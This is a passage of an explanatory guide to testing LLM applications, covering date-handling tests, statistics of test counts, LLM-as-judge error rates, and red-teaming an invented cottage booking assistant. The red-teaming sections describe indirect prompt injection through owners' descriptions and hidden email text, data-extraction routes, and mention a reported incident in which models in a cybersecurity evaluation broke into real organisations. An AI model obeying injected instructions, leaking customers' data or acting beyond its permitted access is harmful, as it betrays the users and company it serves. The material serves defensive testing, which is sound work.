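For the cottage website, the rows might include month lengths, year ends, relative dates such as "in ten days", sentences with several conditions, and missing information. Research on dates suggests other rows. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in five languages and found that accuracy fell sharply in languages with little training data and with rarer calendars. In *Date Fragments* (2025), models did much better on date formats with separators, such as 2027-02-15, than on those without. These findings don't, however, give error rates for the model the developer is using. Testing how the model handles customers who deliberately try to mislead it requires red-teaming.

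### Changing one feature at a time

The developer starts with plain cases, such as "the first week of June". If the model fails those, the prompt or the surrounding program probably has a basic fault, and the developer would learn little from harder tests. In each later test, the developer changes one feature.

| Feature changed | Customer's sentence | Today's date | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
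| None | the last two weeks of February | 10 January 2027 | 15–28 February 2027 |
| Leap year | the last two weeks of February | 10 January 2028 | 16–29 February 2028 |
| February already over this year | the last two weeks of February | 10 March 2026 | 15–28 February 2027 |
| Range crosses the year end | two weeks from 25 December | 10 January 2027 | 25 December 2027–7 January 2028 |
| Missing information | the last two weeks | 10 January 2027 | ask |
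| Contradiction | the last two weeks of February, from 3 March | 10 January 2027 | ask |

If the model repeatedly fails on a problem set in a leap year but succeeds on the same problem in an ordinary year, the leap year is the likely cause, because nothing else changed. If the test had also changed the wording and the number of conditions, any of the three changes could have caused the failure.

*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) applied this principle to dates because earlier tests had mixed reading, arithmetic and output format in one score. One task was to convert a messy date into a standard format, and another was to add 250 days to a date already in that format. A third combined the skills by asking whether someone who starts preparing on one date will be ready by another.

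On the combined task, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 54% to 68% of the time when it answered a yes-or-no question directly or after seeing worked examples, and every time when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Gemini 3 Flash Preview added 250 days correctly in all 100 cases with one plain prompt, but in 24 with a prompt that included one set of worked examples. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 inputs, but differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. The developer therefore needs to keep the prompt fixed while varying the inputs, and can't assume that a boundary found with one prompt holds for another.

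Changing one feature at a time misses faults that appear only when two features occur together. A model might handle leap years and spelling mistakes separately but fail on "the last two weeks of Febuary" in 2028. The number of combinations grows quickly, and six features with three values each have 729. Testing pairs of features takes fewer tests, and developers can start with the features that caused errors on their own.

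### Checking relations between answers

Customers' real sentences make good test inputs, but somebody has to work out the right answer to each one. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids some of this work by checking how two answers relate. A program that squares numbers must give the same result for *x* and −*x*, for example, and a tester can check this without knowing the result. In general form, a metamorphic relation is

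$$R_i(x_1,x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),f(x_2))$$

If the two inputs have the relation $R_i$, then the model's two answers must have the relation $R_o$.

On the cottage website, "the final two weeks of February" must give the same date range as "the last two weeks of February". If the customer asks for "a week, starting ten days from now", moving today's date by seven days must move both ends of the range by seven days. The relation has to suit the request, because moving today's date from 10 to 17 January shouldn't change the range for "the last two weeks of February". Relations also miss consistent errors, because a model that always returns a range one day too early satisfies both relations.

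Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured the effect of these weaknesses. They ran 561,267 tests with 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, on tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. On average, the models' outputs broke the relation in 18% of the tests. They checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. They sampled equally from every relation, task and model, so the percentage among all violations could differ. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad change to the input, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

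The original inputs had human labels, so Cho and colleagues could also compare the two methods. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, so only the label exposed the error. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which usually pointed to a problem with the changed input. Checking answers against labels revealed more faults, but checking relations revealed some that the first method missed, and it required no labelling.

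### How many tests are enough?

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a step is reliable. A step that fails 5% of the time will still pass five runs in a row about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A product that chains five such steps will also work only about 77% of the time, if their errors are independent.

Repeating a test also shows whether a failure is stable. Cho and colleagues reran every failing test until each had ten results. Of these tests, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. But repeating one input doesn't test other inputs, so running "the last two weeks of February" 60 times can't reveal a problem with December.

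To estimate how often the model fails across customers' requests, the developer needs a random sample of different requests. Suppose 60 independent requests all produce correct answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For *n* requests without a failure, it is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

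For 60 requests, the exact limit is 4.9%, so even if all 60 succeed, the model could still fail on nearly one request in 20. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure. The formula doesn't work for six requests reworded ten times each, because a model that misreads one request will probably misread its rewordings too.

The same arithmetic helps to find where a model starts to fail. Suppose a developer can accept an error rate of 5% and wants to know how many conditions a sentence can contain before the model exceeds that rate. They generate 60 varied sentences at each level and compute the right answers with ordinary code. Each row below adds a condition to the row above, and today's date is again 10 January 2027.

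| Conditions | Example | Right answer | Errors in 60 | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a week in February | 1–7 February | 0 | 4.9% |
| 2 | … starting on a Saturday | 6–12 February | 1 | 7.7% |
| 3 | … after the 10th | 13–19 February | 3 | 12.4% |
| 4 | … not over Valentine's Day | 20–26 February | 12 | 30.4% |

The model just meets the standard on sentences with one condition. It clearly fails on sentences with four, because a model with a true error rate of 5% would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of making 12 or more errors in 60 tests. The true error rate for two and three conditions could be above or below 5%, so the developer should run the next few hundred tests on those sentences.

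If a feature such as message length has many levels, the developer can test the middle of the range first and then the middle of whichever half contains the rise in errors. This saves tests but assumes that errors increase steadily. They may not, so it is worth testing a few points on either side of the apparent boundary.

Inputs chosen to cause failure can't be used to estimate the failure rate in use. In the table, the model fails on 20% of sentences with four conditions. If only 2% of requests contain such sentences and the model fails on 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is about 1.4% (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01). A random sample of requests can be used to estimate that rate, but 300 requests would include only about six sentences with four conditions, too few to show where the model starts to fail.

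### From a failure to a saved test

When a model fails on a long message, many details could be the cause. Suppose a customer writes on 10 January 2028, "Hello, there are four of us and a dog, and we'd like to be near the sea for the last two weeks of February." The model returns 15 to 28 February, but the right answer is 16 to 29 February. The developer removes the greeting, then the dog, then the sea, and the error remains. The error disappears when the developer changes the year to 2027. It therefore doesn't depend on the extra details, and the leap year is the likely cause.

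The developer should run each shortened version several times. If a failure occurs in 60% of runs, a single run has a 40% chance of passing, and that pass could make the developer think they had removed the cause. The chance that five runs all pass is about 1%.

The developer then saves the shortest failing input as a test, along with the date, the right answer and the number of runs that must pass. They rerun the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. Cho and colleagues suggest also running metamorphic tests automatically after each change to see whether the failure rate has risen. Because the developer keeps adjusting the prompt until the saved tests pass, those tests gradually become a poor measure of general performance. Each rerun should therefore include some new inputs.

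Finding the cause of a failure may not tell the developer how to fix it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failing test of ordinary software leads to a particular place in the code, while a fault in a model may lie in billions of parameters that the developer can't correct. The developer can instead reword the prompt, filter the output or give the model less to do.

One promising way to handle dates is to give the model less to do. The system in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) uses a neural model to find phrases such as "within five weeks" and ordinary code to calculate the date. Ordinary code would struggle to do the whole job. When Gaere and von Wangenheim tried six date-reading libraries on their messy dates, the best one read only 36% correctly, while GPT-5 read 89% to 98% correctly, depending on the prompt. On the cottage website,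 the model could return "February, last, two weeks", and a function could turn that into a date range, getting leap years right every time if it was written correctly.

### Grading the answers

Exact checks should come first, because they take few resources and give the same result every time. A program can compare the model's two dates with the right ones, but the comparison has to be as strict as the product requires. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) compared only the month and year for one set of date questions. On the cottage website, that check would accept 15 to 28 February 2028. Gaere and von Wangenheim accepted a reply if any date in it was right, and they note that this overstates accuracy for a product that needs a single answer.

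Other qualities need human judgement. When a request is unclear, the website might have the model ask the customer a question, and no exact check can decide whether that question is clear and polite. People should grade a sample first, although they will also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if a developer treats human grades as the truth, a judge's measured error rates show how often it disagrees with the graders, not how often it is wrong. Having two people grade the same answers would at least show where they disagree.

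A language model can judge answers when people can't read them all, but the developer has to measure its errors. Shankar and colleagues had GPT-4 write automatic checks for two products, some as code and others as prompts for a model. They used 16 graded outputs to select checks, and compared the selected checks with their own grades. On medical summaries, the selected checks caught only 33% of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but rejected 39% of the good ones. A developer who relied on the medical checks alone would have had an over-reliance rate of 67%. Newer models may write better checks, but a developer would need to repeat the comparison to find out.

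Measuring a judge takes two numbers. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the share of answers the judge accepts will be

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and the developer can recover the true accuracy with

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Under this judge, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 66%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 84%. An improvement of 30 percentage points would therefore appear to be 18.

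The developer can estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from human-graded answers, but the correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on new answers. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), comparing two models is more fragile than measuring one because the judge may make different errors on each model's answers.

The examples in the judge's prompt can also skew its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given mostly accepted answers as examples accepted far too many new ones, which inflated measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 percentage points. An equally strong tilt towards rejected examples had no such effect. The paper suggests balancing the examples and averaging the results over several sets of them.

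When the judge compares two answers, the developer should also swap their order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even a relatively strong judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap. Majority votes among copies of one model also helped less than they would have if the copies had made independent errors.

### Testing code that a model wrote

The developer can apply much of the same method to generated code. Suppose a coding assistant writes a function that calculates the last two weeks of any month. A single test that expects 15 to 28 February 2027 would pass even if the function assumed that February always has 28 days.

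A property-based test states a rule that every answer must satisfy, and a testing tool generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. In Python, using a library called Hypothesis, the test might look like this:

```python
@given(st.integers(2000, 2100), st.integers(1, 12))
def test_last_two_weeks(year, month):
    start, end = last_two_weeks(year, month)
    assert (end - start).days == 13
    assert (end.year, end.month) == (year, month)
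    assert (end + timedelta(days=1)).day == 1
```

The tool chooses a year and a month. The test then checks that the range contains 14 days, that it ends in the right month, and that the following day is the first of a month. For February 2028, the faulty function returns 28 February as the last day, and the final check fails because the next day is the 29th.

Random inputs can still miss this fault. Only 25 of the 1,212 months from 2000 to 2100 are leap-year Februaries. If the tool chose months uniformly at random, the chance of including at least one of these would be only 34% with 20 inputs and 88% with 100. Ordinary code runs so quickly that the developer could test all 1,212 months.

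The developer can also compare the function's output with that of a second implementation, such as a slow one that lists every day of the month and takes the last 14. If the outputs differ, at least one implementation is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence if the same model wrote both, because the model can make the same mistake twice.

Generated tests can also repeat the model's misreading. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes a model that was given a faulty function for comparing text, treated the fault as intended behaviour, and wrote a test that required it.

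Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied this problem using code and tests that language models had written for standard programming tasks. They collected 73,785 faulty programs and discarded 43,272 whose faults almost any test would reveal. From the rest, they kept the fault that was hardest to detect for each task, leaving 6,066. The tests triggered a wrong result for 32% to 39% of these faults but flagged it as wrong for only 1% to 2%, mainly because the expected answers in the tests were also wrong.

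Hamidi and colleagues then had models write the expected answers from the task description without seeing the code, which improved detection by only about 6.6% on average. The low detection rates apply to the hardest faults, and the code came from models such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, not their makers' most powerful models. Even so, the results give developers good reason to work out some expected answers themselves, using the rules they set at the start, before reading the code.

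Generated tests can still be useful. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that when the model had relevant context from the project, its tests detected real bugs at four times the rate of general-purpose human tests. The comparison used only 29 bugs, and human tests written specifically for those parts of the code might have done better.

### Which techniques find the most faults?

The clearest comparisons come from research on ordinary code, which often uses mutation testing. Researchers make many small changes to a program, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) used this method on 40 projects and found that each property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which checks one small part of a program. Property-based tests caught 76% of the mutants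 they detected within the first 20 inputs.

Property-based tests can have a high yield per test and still add little to an existing set. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), they were 6 to 33 times as productive per test as hand-written examples in four parts of a program, but they detected only 3 of 366 mutants that the examples had missed. A developer with few tests would probably gain more from adding properties than one who already has hundreds of good examples.

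Generated properties detect some types of fault less often than others. In *PROGRESS* (2026), they detected 58% of 562 artificial bugs, but only 20% of those that shifted a boundary in a condition, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". Date code has many boundaries, so the developer should still write examples for month ends and leap years by hand. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) studied 16 problems whose standard solutions had failed on extended tests, and they also recommend combining properties with examples.

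Artificial bugs may differ from real ones, so results from working software are especially useful. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had models write properties for ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23. The researchers also compared the better of their two test writers with fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzers built for a particular kind of program exercised more code than the test writer did in the compilers and the PostgreSQL database, but less in PyTorch, a machine learning library.

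The evidence on testing language models themselves doesn't support a similar ranking, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. Ribeiro and colleagues counted the bugs each person found in two hours, while Cho and colleagues counted violations per test. A fair comparison would give developers the same model and amount of time, assign each a different technique, and count the distinct faults they found.

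## What does red-teaming add, and how well do untrained people do it?

The tests in the previous section covered only customers of the cottage website who want to book a cottage and describe their dates as well as they can. In red-teaming, the tester instead plays someone who wants a refund the company doesn't owe them, or an honest customer who pastes in the wrong email. The tester also tests the whole application, including the data the model can read and the actions it can take.

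Suppose the company turns its date reader into a booking assistant. The assistant uses cottage owners' descriptions to answer questions, and it can look up bookings, change dates and issue refunds. Text from strangers now reaches a model that can read private data and spend the company's money. This example and its results are also invented.

### Who could misuse it, and what harm would follow?

Security engineers start with a threat model, a list of who might misuse a system, how, and with what result. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the one that Microsoft's red team uses. For each case, it names the system, the person the team is imitating, the steps that person takes, the weakness that allows those steps and the resulting harm. The team advises starting from the harm and working back to the ways someone could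 cause it, because this makes the findings more likely to concern real risks.

For the booking assistant, the list might begin like this.

| Who supplies the text | What the assistant can do | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who wants money | Issue refunds | The company refunds a stay that has already taken place |
| A thief posing as a customer | Look up bookings | The assistant reveals a family's address and the dates they will be away |
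| A cottage owner | Read owners' descriptions | Text in one description makes the assistant steer customers away from other cottages |
| An honest customer with two bookings | Change dates | The assistant changes the wrong booking |

Microsoft's team also imitates users who mean no harm, like the customer with two bookings. In one operation, its testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone produces it deliberately, yet most safety research assumes a hostile user.

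The risk depends on the product as well as the model. A mistake could do far more damage when a model summarises patients' medical records than when the same model helps someone write a story. A more capable model can also be open to more attacks. Larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, which may also make them more likely to follow malicious ones. A developer who switches to a better model should therefore repeat the red-team tests.

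Testing only the model would miss many faults. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, divides red-teaming into four parts. Testers examine the model, the prompts and filters around it, the wider system with its storage and connections, and live use, in which people or other programs may try to manipulate it.

One of the flaws Microsoft found was in an application's video-processing software rather than in a model. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which let an attacker reach the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut off its access to the network. Engineers who know ordinary web security could find and fix such a flaw without knowing anything about language models.

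### Why a stricter prompt does not stop prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data share the context window. In the booking assistant, the model reads owners' descriptions alongside the company's instructions and may follow instructions in either. The software can mark where each part begins, and the model's makers can train it to prioritize the company's instructions, but neither measure guarantees that it will.

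The attacker and the victim are often different people. A customer can type a malicious instruction directly, but in indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in a document, web page or message that the application reads later. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text, and when the recipient asks for a summary, the assistant shows them a malicious link.

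Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to ignore any instructions in the descriptions may help, but like any instruction in a prompt, it can fail. Suppose it cuts an attack's chance of success to 1%. That error rate might be acceptable for honest customers' dates, but an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and can do better by rewording the attack after each failure.

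Microsoft's team tells developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that a model given private information can reveal it. The team cites a theoretical result that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. The result doesn't show that an attacker could find that prompt at a reasonable cost, so it says little about how often attacks succeed. But it helps explain why the team expects filters and better training to reduce the risk without eliminating it. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

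Limiting what the application can do is a more dependable protection. Ordinary code in the refund function can check that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer, that the stay hasn't started, and that the refund is no larger than the payment. If the code is correct, an invalid refund will fail whatever the model writes. OWASP's *AI security testing* warns that injection can defeat a control that exists only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). It recommends testing permissions by sending requests to the tools without going through the model.

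Code can block a refund, but it can't easily detect whether an owner's hidden text has made the assistant's advice about cottages unfair. For that risk, the developer must rely on weaker measures, such as filtering descriptions before the model reads them and reviewing a sample of its answers.

Practitioners consider prompt injection a serious problem. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2026 list of security risks for language model applications puts it first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving an application more power to act than it needs). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it has come first three years in a row, although there are relatively few recorded incidents. Attackers may seldom use it, or victims may seldom notice or report it. The ranking reflects how dangerous practitioners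 judge prompt injection to be, so it doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

### A session from scope to retest

Before testing the booking assistant, the tester writes down the versions of the model, prompt and tools, the harms to look for, and the time available. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for this stage and later ones, including how much risk is acceptable, whether the testers have the same resources as a real attacker, and who is responsible for fixing what they find.

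The tester then sets up a copy of the application with the same settings as the live one, but fills it with invented customers. Each customer has a distinctive phone number, so a simple program can search every answer for a number that shouldn't be there. OWASP recommends pairing each test input with an automatic check of this kind wherever possible. The tester must also isolate the copy from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that a misconfiguration had left test machines connected to the internet, and that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations.

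The tester begins with ordinary requests, including some that the assistant should refuse. Otherwise, the tester couldn't tell whether an attack had defeated a safeguard or the safeguard had never worked. The tester then calls the lookup function directly to request another customer's booking, and tries to get the same information through the chat. Some of these conversations should be long, since OWASP warns that limits that hold in the first message may fail by the tenth.

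To test indirect injection, the tester submits a cottage description through the form that owners use. Pasting the text straight into the prompt would be quicker but would bypass any filters between the form and the model. If the description caused the assistant to reveal another customer's phone number in 3 of 20 runs, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant version 14, with the live prompt and tools |
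| Route | Description submitted through the owners' form (full text in a restricted file) |
| Result | Another customer's phone number revealed in 3 of 20 runs |
| Harm | An owner who also uses the chat could collect customers' phone numbers |
| Weakness | The lookup function returns any booking, whoever is logged in |
| Fix | The function returns only the logged-in customer's bookings |
| Retest | Direct requests to the function, the original attack, reworded attacks and ordinary requests |

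A developer in a hurry might add a warning to the prompt instead of changing the function. If 20 more runs then revealed nothing, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, barely below the 15% in the record. The change to the function is much easier to verify. The developer can request someone else's booking directly from the function, without using the model, and the function should refuse every time.

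The retest includes ordinary requests because a fix can break something that worked. For instance, a customer may no longer be able to ask about a booking their partner made. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can also create new risks. Microsoft's team put the Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. The developer can add the attack to the saved tests that run whenever the model or prompt changes.

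OWASP asks testers to report how often an attack succeeds, not just whether it succeeded once. It also counts gaps in coverage as findings, so a tester who had no time to try the refund function should report that. A rare failure can still matter if the harm is severe. A 1% chance of a clumsy answer is acceptable, but a 1% chance of sending a customer's address to a thief may not be.

### People and automated tools

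Automated tools can repeat an attack thousands of times and vary its wording, which would take too long by hand. Microsoft's red team built a free tool for this called PyRIT. It includes collections of test prompts, programs that convert them to other encodings, ready-made strategies and automatic scoring.

People are better at deciding what to attack and at combining weaknesses in different parts of a system. In one Microsoft operation, testers got an application to reveal which internal functions it had. They then planted text that made it write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. The testers wrote the prompts by hand.

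People also have to judge some of the results. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model can recognise hate speech reasonably well but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. The cottage company can search automatically for leaked phone numbers, but a person has to decide whether a reply to an angry customer commits the company to a refund.

Finding a serious fault doesn't always take advanced skills. Microsoft's team found that simple methods often work as well as ones that require access to a model's internal workings. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused to produce illegal content when testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the same words in an image. Anyone who thought of this test could carry it out.

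These lessons come from one company's experience, not from a trial that tested people and tools on the same system for the same amount of time. Microsoft also has an interest in presenting its tool as useful. Still, it makes sense to have a person find a promising line of attack and a tool repeat and vary it.

*OWASP Red Teaming*, a guide from the testing-software company Promptfoo, quotes advice from NIST, the US standards institute, that the quality of red-teaming results is related to the team's background and expertise. NIST adds that a team with varied backgrounds can find flaws in the different settings where people will use the system. For the booking assistant, a security engineer would know how to test the lookup function, and someone from customer support would know how people argue for refunds.

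### Can red-teaming show that a system is safe?

Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They examined public reports of six exercises, on systems including GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and reviewed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it, which harms to look for or what to publish. Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, but only half of the reports gave specific examples, and none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model.

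The reply is that red-teaming can find faults but could never certify their absence. Feffer and colleagues accept much of this. They note that in all six cases red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they describe such tests as necessary but perhaps insufficient. Their objection therefore applies mainly to what companies and regulators infer from the tests. A customer learns very little from being told only that a company red-teamed its assistant. A report of the routes tested, the failure rate on each and the areas left untested is much more useful.

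The six cases were not a representative sample, and all date from before 2024. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may do more than they disclose. But undisclosed testing doesn't answer the objection, since outsiders can't credit a company for tests they don't know about.

A team can roughly estimate how many faults it has missed by having two people test separately. Suppose one finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four are the same. The second tester found 40% of the first tester's faults. If the second tester's eight faults are also 40% of all the faults, there are about 20 in total, and the two have found 14 of them. The estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. When some are much easier than others, both testers tend to find the easy ones, and the estimate is too low.

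That problem is likely in practice. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues describe, testers with limited time kept attacking the same area because it was easy to get harmful output there, so harder areas may have gone untested. Crowdsourced testers in these exercises generally spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while experts on two other exercises worked for six or seven months.

### How untrained people test

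The crowdsourced testers knew that their job was to attack the system, but people who build their own chatbot may not think of attacking it. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) is an early study of how people without AI expertise write prompts. According to the summary in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026), participants judged a prompt from a single trial and expected a model to respond to instructions as a person would.

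Xiao and colleagues studied what happened when such chatbots reached real users. They ran an online course for 87 educators in higher education on the abilities and limits of AI, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers. As an assignment, the educators built chatbots on Playlab, a website where people create them by writing instructions in ordinary language. They could then release the chatbots to students or colleagues. The researchers conclude that even after this training, the educators still needed to learn red-teaming.

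The educators built 214 chatbots and released 36 of them to users. The researchers collected 17,407 messages from February 2025 to July 2026. The messages came from 713 conversations between the chatbots and the educators who built them, 125 with other people on the course and 902 with end users. A language model sorted the messages into categories, and a person checked a sample. For each chatbot, the researchers could compare the kinds of use its builder had tried with the kinds that appeared later.

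The builders had tried 91% of the kinds of desired use that later appeared, but only 26% of the adversarial kinds. Adversarial use included asking for answers that the chatbot was supposed to withhold, having it write a student's work, trying to get around its restrictions, and looking for ways to avoid detection. End users used 14 chatbots adversarially, and the builders had tried any kind of adversarial use on only seven of them.

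Builders' tests often missed a failure that was common in use. Giving away an answer made up 38% of the failures in end users' conversations, but only 4% of those in builders' conversations. In users' conversations, 92% of these failures occurred in chatbots whose prompts already told them not to give direct answers. Users sought direct answers from eight chatbots, but builders had tested for this on only two. Most of the educators concerned had written the rule without testing whether the chatbot would follow it.

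The 92% figure shows that an instruction in a prompt can fail in ordinary use, when the attacker may be a student with a deadline and no technical skill. It doesn't mean that the instruction against giving answers usually failed. The researchers judged each chatbot against its own prompt, so a chatbot without that instruction would seldom count as having broken it.

Most of the testing was brief. The median educator held three test conversations, and for 61% of the chatbots that educators tested, all the test conversations took place on one day before release. Only 14% of the chatbots went through repeated testing and revision. Chatbots with more testing didn't fail less often after release. Xiao and colleagues suggest that educators had tested the wrong things, which fits the low coverage of adversarial use. But with only 36 released chatbots, the study could easily have missed a benefit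 from testing, and educators may also have tested the more difficult chatbots more.

The 26% is a rough figure because it represents only 6 of 23 combinations of a chatbot and a kind of adversarial use. One more match would have raised it to 30%. Treating the combinations as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 46%, but the real uncertainty is larger because several combinations involved the same chatbot. The 91% may also overstate the educators' performance, because a builder's test counted if it had the same general purpose as a later user's message, even if the questions were very different.

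The study has other limits. The educators took no test before the course, so the study can't show whether the course improved their testing. Playlab kept no history of changes to prompts, which made revisions hard to trace, and its anonymous links prevented the researchers from telling users apart. The model that sorted the messages made some mistakes. Its agreement with a human checker was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

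The participants were also educators, not software engineers. Engineers may do better, because many of them routinely test unexpected inputs. But the professional Java developers in the earlier experiment rarely asked Copilot about security, even though they knew the researchers would assess it. An engineer who expects cooperative customers could overlook hostile ones, just as a teacher overlooks students who want a shortcut.

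Comparable figures for engineers are hard to find. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports interviews with five practitioners, who worked on products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations, about how their teams find and fix failures. These interviews can show how some teams work, but not what share of later attacks they had tested. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025) describes the prompts in software projects as often written and managed ad hoc. A team that works this way may be unable to tell which version of a prompt failed, or to repeat an attack on the corrected version.

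A company could measure its own coverage as Xiao and colleagues did. It would need to keep its test conversations, sort a sample of users' messages by purpose, and count how many of those purposes its testers had tried. The next session would then start with the purposes they had missed.

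## Does teaching people or changing the tool reduce over-reliance?

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance by teaching people where a model tends to fail and by changing how a tool presents its answers. Either approach can lower the over-reliance rate just by making people use the tool less, so the number of answers people get right is a more informative measure. It reflects both the tool's wrong answers that they avoid and the right ones that they reject.

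### Teaching people where a model fails

A developer who knows that an assistant often mishandles time zones can check time-zone code closely and spend less time on the rest. "Code that handles time zones" is a failure pattern, a description of a group of inputs on which a model is often wrong. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a system that finds such groups automatically and tested whether teaching people about them helps.

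The system starts with tasks whose answers are known, along with records of how people did alone and when they chose to use the AI. It turns each task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar tasks get similar numbers. It then looks for groups of neighbouring tasks on which people would do better if they changed their habits, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it. For a group *N*, the gain from a new rule is

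$$G(N)=\sum_{i\in N}\left(\ell_i^{\text{habit}}-\ell_i^{\text{rule}}\right)$$

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one, *G* is the number of errors people would avoid by following the rule.

A language model then describes each group in words, and the system looks for examples that don't fit the description. In one illustration, the group contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The system found a similar photograph outside the group, showing a city street full of cars, and the language model used it to correct the description.

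Participants first read a card with general information about the AI, such as its training data and average accuracy. In each lesson, they tried an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of the group with advice on whether to use the AI for it. They then repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

The lessons helped people use an image model built to detect traffic lights in blurred photographs. The model alone was right 79.0% of the time. People who used it without lessons were right 77.2% of the time, and those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time (p = 0.042 after a correction for multiple comparisons). Each group had 50 people. Those who took the lessons also chose the AI's answer for more of the photographs (25.5% compared with 16.5%), so they didn't improve by avoiding the AI.

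It is less clear that the failure patterns caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples and received feedback, but did not read descriptions of the failure patterns. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the improvement. But the difference between 80.4% and 82.6% could also be chance, so practice with feedback may have produced much of the gain.

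The lessons made no difference when participants worked with a language model. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. People alone answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and the model alone answered 72.9% correctly. People with the model scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them, and both groups chose the model's answer about equally often. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the model had far more knowledge than the participants, and because its explanations often included expressions of doubt, which already gave people some warning of its errors.

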